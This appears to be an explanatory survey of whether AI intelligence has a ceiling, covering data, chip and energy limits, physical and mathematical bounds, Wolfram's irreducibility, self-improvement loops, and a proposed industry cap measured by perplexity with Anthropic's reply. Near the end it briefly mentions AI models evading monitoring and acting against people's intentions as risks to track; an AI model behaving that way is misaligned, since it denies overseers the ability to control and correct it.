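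### Data, chips and energy

*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that data fundamentally limits intelligence, whatever a mind is made of. It draws on scaling laws and Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which credits human achievements largely to knowledge cultures build up over generations. On this view, a bigger brain with the same experience would be only slightly more intelligent.

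The Chinchilla formula supports part of this argument, because adding parameters to a model doesn't remove the loss that comes from finite data. But the size of that loss depends on the learning method, and people learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that models use. AI systems can also make new data by attempting problems and checking the answers. The argument for a data limit is most convincing where answers have to be checked in the outside world. For example, greater intelligence can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow its patients for five years.

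Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* finds it plausible that AI systems could improve very quickly once they automate AI research. It is less confident that a large supply of extremely skilled AI workers would be enough to produce futuristic technologies within a couple of years, since other shortages might hold those technologies back. A limit on what intelligence can achieve quickly is different from a limit on intelligence itself, though the two could look much the same from the outside.

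A lack of money or energy could stop progress before a lack of data does. *The Structural Limits of AI*, an opinion piece by viksit, predicts that AI's economics will collapse before its science does, because each gain in capability takes exponentially more computation and energy. The premise about computation fits the scaling laws. Each halving of the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, so going from 10^26 training operations to 10^29, a thousandfold increase, would halve it less than twice.

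A rough calculation shows when energy would become a hard limit. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second using 700 watts. If real training runs at about a third of that speed, each operation takes roughly 2 × 10^−12 joules.

| Training operations | Energy at that efficiency | Share of the world's yearly electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 56 gigawatt-hours | 0.0002% |
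| 10^29 | 56 terawatt-hours | 0.2% |
| 10^32 | 56,000 terawatt-hours | Nearly 200% |

At this efficiency, a run a million times larger than 10^26 operations would be impossible, and one a thousand times larger would be extremely expensive. But the calculation assumes that chips and methods don't improve, and methods have been getting several times more efficient each year. The collapse that *The Structural Limits of AI* predicts would happen only if costs rose faster than both efficiency and the value of what the models produce, and the essay gives no figures to show that they will.

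### What physics and mathematics rule out

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules as heat. The H100 at full speed uses about 240 million times that much for each operation. Each operation erases many bits, but even if it had to erase a thousand, its energy use could still fall by a factor of 240,000. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use even less.

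The speed of light limits how large a tightly connected machine can be. Light covers 6,000 kilometres in the 20 milliseconds or so that a signal takes to travel between distant parts of the human cortex, so a machine the width of a continent could send signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does. Hofman's maximum for human-like brains doesn't apply to such a machine.

Any given piece of hardware must have a ceiling on intelligence. A computer with a fixed memory can run only a finite number of different programs, so on any test with a definite score, at least one of them gets the highest score. This argument doesn't show how far today's programs are from that one, and there are far too many possible programs to search.

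Some tasks are also mathematically impossible for any computer. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Unlike the limit on transformers that answer in one pass, this limit can't be overcome by adding more steps.

Other limits apply to tasks that are possible but take too long. One example is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A standard method always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

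The unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, and choosing a value for one fixes the other. Khot conjectured that for some of these puzzles, it is extremely hard even to tell whether nearly all of the rules can be satisfied together or hardly any can. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture. The limit it establishes presumably applies to all AI systems.

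But such limits apply to the worst cases. A method with a guarantee of 87.8 per cent often does much better on the networks people care about. These proofs allow for a large gap between human ability and the best any machine could do.

### Does intelligence approach an asymptote?

Several writers have tried to reason about the ceiling without tying it to one resource. Arle argues that intelligence approaches an asymptote, a value it gets ever closer to but never passes. This is plausible for a fixed design. Hofman fitted a maximum for brains, Khatri fitted one for training runs, and a transformer answering in one pass can't do certain tasks on inputs of every length.

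Each of those limits depends on particular constraints, though, and changing the constraints can remove or move the limit. For instance, a transformer can write down intermediate steps, and developers can replace a trained model with a larger one. The thesis holds for intelligence in general only if there is a limit that no new design, tool or form of cooperation could raise. It also has to specify how intelligence is measured. Accuracy per step can't exceed 100%, but task length has no maximum, so the thesis could be true on one measure and false on another.

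Intelligence almost certainly has some ceiling, because a finite amount of matter and energy can perform only a finite amount of computation. But this is no reason to expect progress to slow soon.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram starts from the structure of the world instead of the structure of the mind. He observes that artificial networks have passed a series of capability thresholds as they have grown, and asks what might lie beyond the roughly 100 trillion connections of a human brain. His answer depends on two ideas he has defended for decades.

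The first is the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that all processes above a very low threshold of complexity perform equally sophisticated computations, whether in a brain, a storm or a simple program. The second, computational irreducibility, follows from the first. If a storm's computations are as sophisticated as a brain's, the brain can't in general predict what the storm will do in fewer steps than the storm takes to do it.

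A standard example is rule 30, which fills in rows of black and white cells. Each new cell depends on three cells in the row above. It takes the opposite colour to the left-hand cell if either of the other two is black, and otherwise copies the left-hand cell. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell produces

1

111

11001

with the rows centred under one another. Anyone can work out the next row, but the pattern soon looks random, and Wolfram regards it as irreducible: to find the millionth row, you essentially have to compute the ones before it. An eclipse is the opposite case, because astronomers can calculate its date centuries ahead without tracing every moment in between.

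Larger minds could still do better than smaller ones. In Wolfram's account, more neurons and connections allow more concepts and more refined models of the world, so a larger brain can find and exploit more of the world's regularities, though it can't find shortcuts where none exist.

In *A New Kind of Science*, a retrospective on the book of that name, Wolfram concedes that the Principle of Computational Equivalence "might not be true". Even if it is true, two minds that can compute the same things may differ vastly in speed. Nobody knows what share of the world's useful regularities people have already found. If that share is small, irreducibility leaves room for minds far more capable than ours.

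Irreducibility also limits prediction more than it limits action. If errors in forecasting a chaotic system double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, since 2^10 ≈ 1,000. But a pilot can land an aeroplane without a ten-day forecast of every gust by continually correcting course, and engineers design machines to be easy to predict.

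*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, approaches the question through resources. It considers what happens once AI systems can design and build better AI systems, and distinguishes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves software, including training algorithms and ways of using computation when a model runs. In the second, AI designs better chips, and in the third, AI and robots manufacture more chips.

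Each loop has a different limit. Better software eventually approaches the best program for the available hardware. Chip design approaches physical limits such as Landauer's, and manufacturing has to stop when energy and materials run out. Progress could also slow long before it reaches any of these limits. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of software, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. But the return on research effort has to shrink as software gets closer to the best possible program.

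Forethought calls its work a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions, so its estimates should count as order-of-magnitude guesses. Human learning is independent evidence that the software limit is some way off. A brain running on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, while a training run of 10^26 operations uses about 16,000 times as much at the efficiency assumed above. The comparison favors the brain, because models also learn a great deal that no single person knows, but it still suggests that learning with much less energy is physically possible.

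OpenAI expects the software loop to speed up soon. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

### Is the human level a ceiling?

Some sceptics place the ceiling close to the human level. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, for example, argues that limits will take effect when AI reaches our level of knowledge, give or take a factor of ten. Its main reason is that Moore's law, the trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors, is slowing down.

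Slower progress in chips would slow AI progress too, but that is no reason to expect AI to slow down at the human level in particular. Human intelligence evolved in brains that had to fit through the birth canal, run on the food our ancestors could find and learn within a lifetime. Machines face none of those constraints, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if their limit were at the same level.

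Mathematics now provides direct evidence that intelligence is not capped at the human level. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of the best mathematicians failed to prove it before it was proved with AI in November 2026. The Unique Games Conjecture had resisted specialists for more than twenty years before OpenAI's proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reports that one of those specialists, Dana Moshkovitz, said the proof uses a completely new construction, which makes it hard to argue that the system only recombined known proofs.

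These results show that AI can go beyond what people had achieved in mathematics, so the level of human mathematics to date is not a ceiling. People might still have found the proofs eventually. The results also don't show how much further AI can go, because solving a problem gives only a lower bound on the solver's ability.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check formal proofs. A system can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from each without waiting for a person or an experiment. In medicine, checking an answer might take years. In politics or the arts, people often disagree about what counts as success, and if human judges supply the reward, they may not recognise an answer better than any they would have thought of. AI could exceed people in these fields too, but success in mathematics is only weak evidence that it will do so in the same way or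 as quickly.

### Limits that people might choose

A ceiling could also come from an agreement among AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such an agreement in November 2026. It would limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

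Any such agreement needs a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity's advantages are that it changes smoothly and doesn't run out of questions as a benchmark does. But Altman and Brockman didn't name a value for the first limit, or suggest who would check that companies complied.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, companies could manipulate it, and limiting only pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions.

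Kaplan supports the first point with OpenAI's own models, using a combined capability score. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), reports another example from the same reply, in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

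If Ivanov's results for open models also hold for the leading closed ones, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Perplexity can also fail as a measure of capability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but might be arbitrarily capable otherwise.

Comparing loss between companies is even harder, because each measures it on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can therefore be compared, not their heights. Establishing a common limit would require testing the companies' models on the same text, which the companies would have to keep out of their training data.

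Different measures also give different rates of AI improvement. OpenAI's loss shows a sharp acceleration in 2026, but two indices that combine the results of many tests do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that could explain the gap. Models may differ in how well they use extra tokens when they answer, which affects test results but not next-token prediction. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

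A limit on how far AI may exceed people needs a human reference point, and perplexity doesn't provide a useful one. People don't produce or judge text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and someone bad at that task could still be an excellent scientist. Besides loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A model could be far beyond people on one of these measures and behind them on another.
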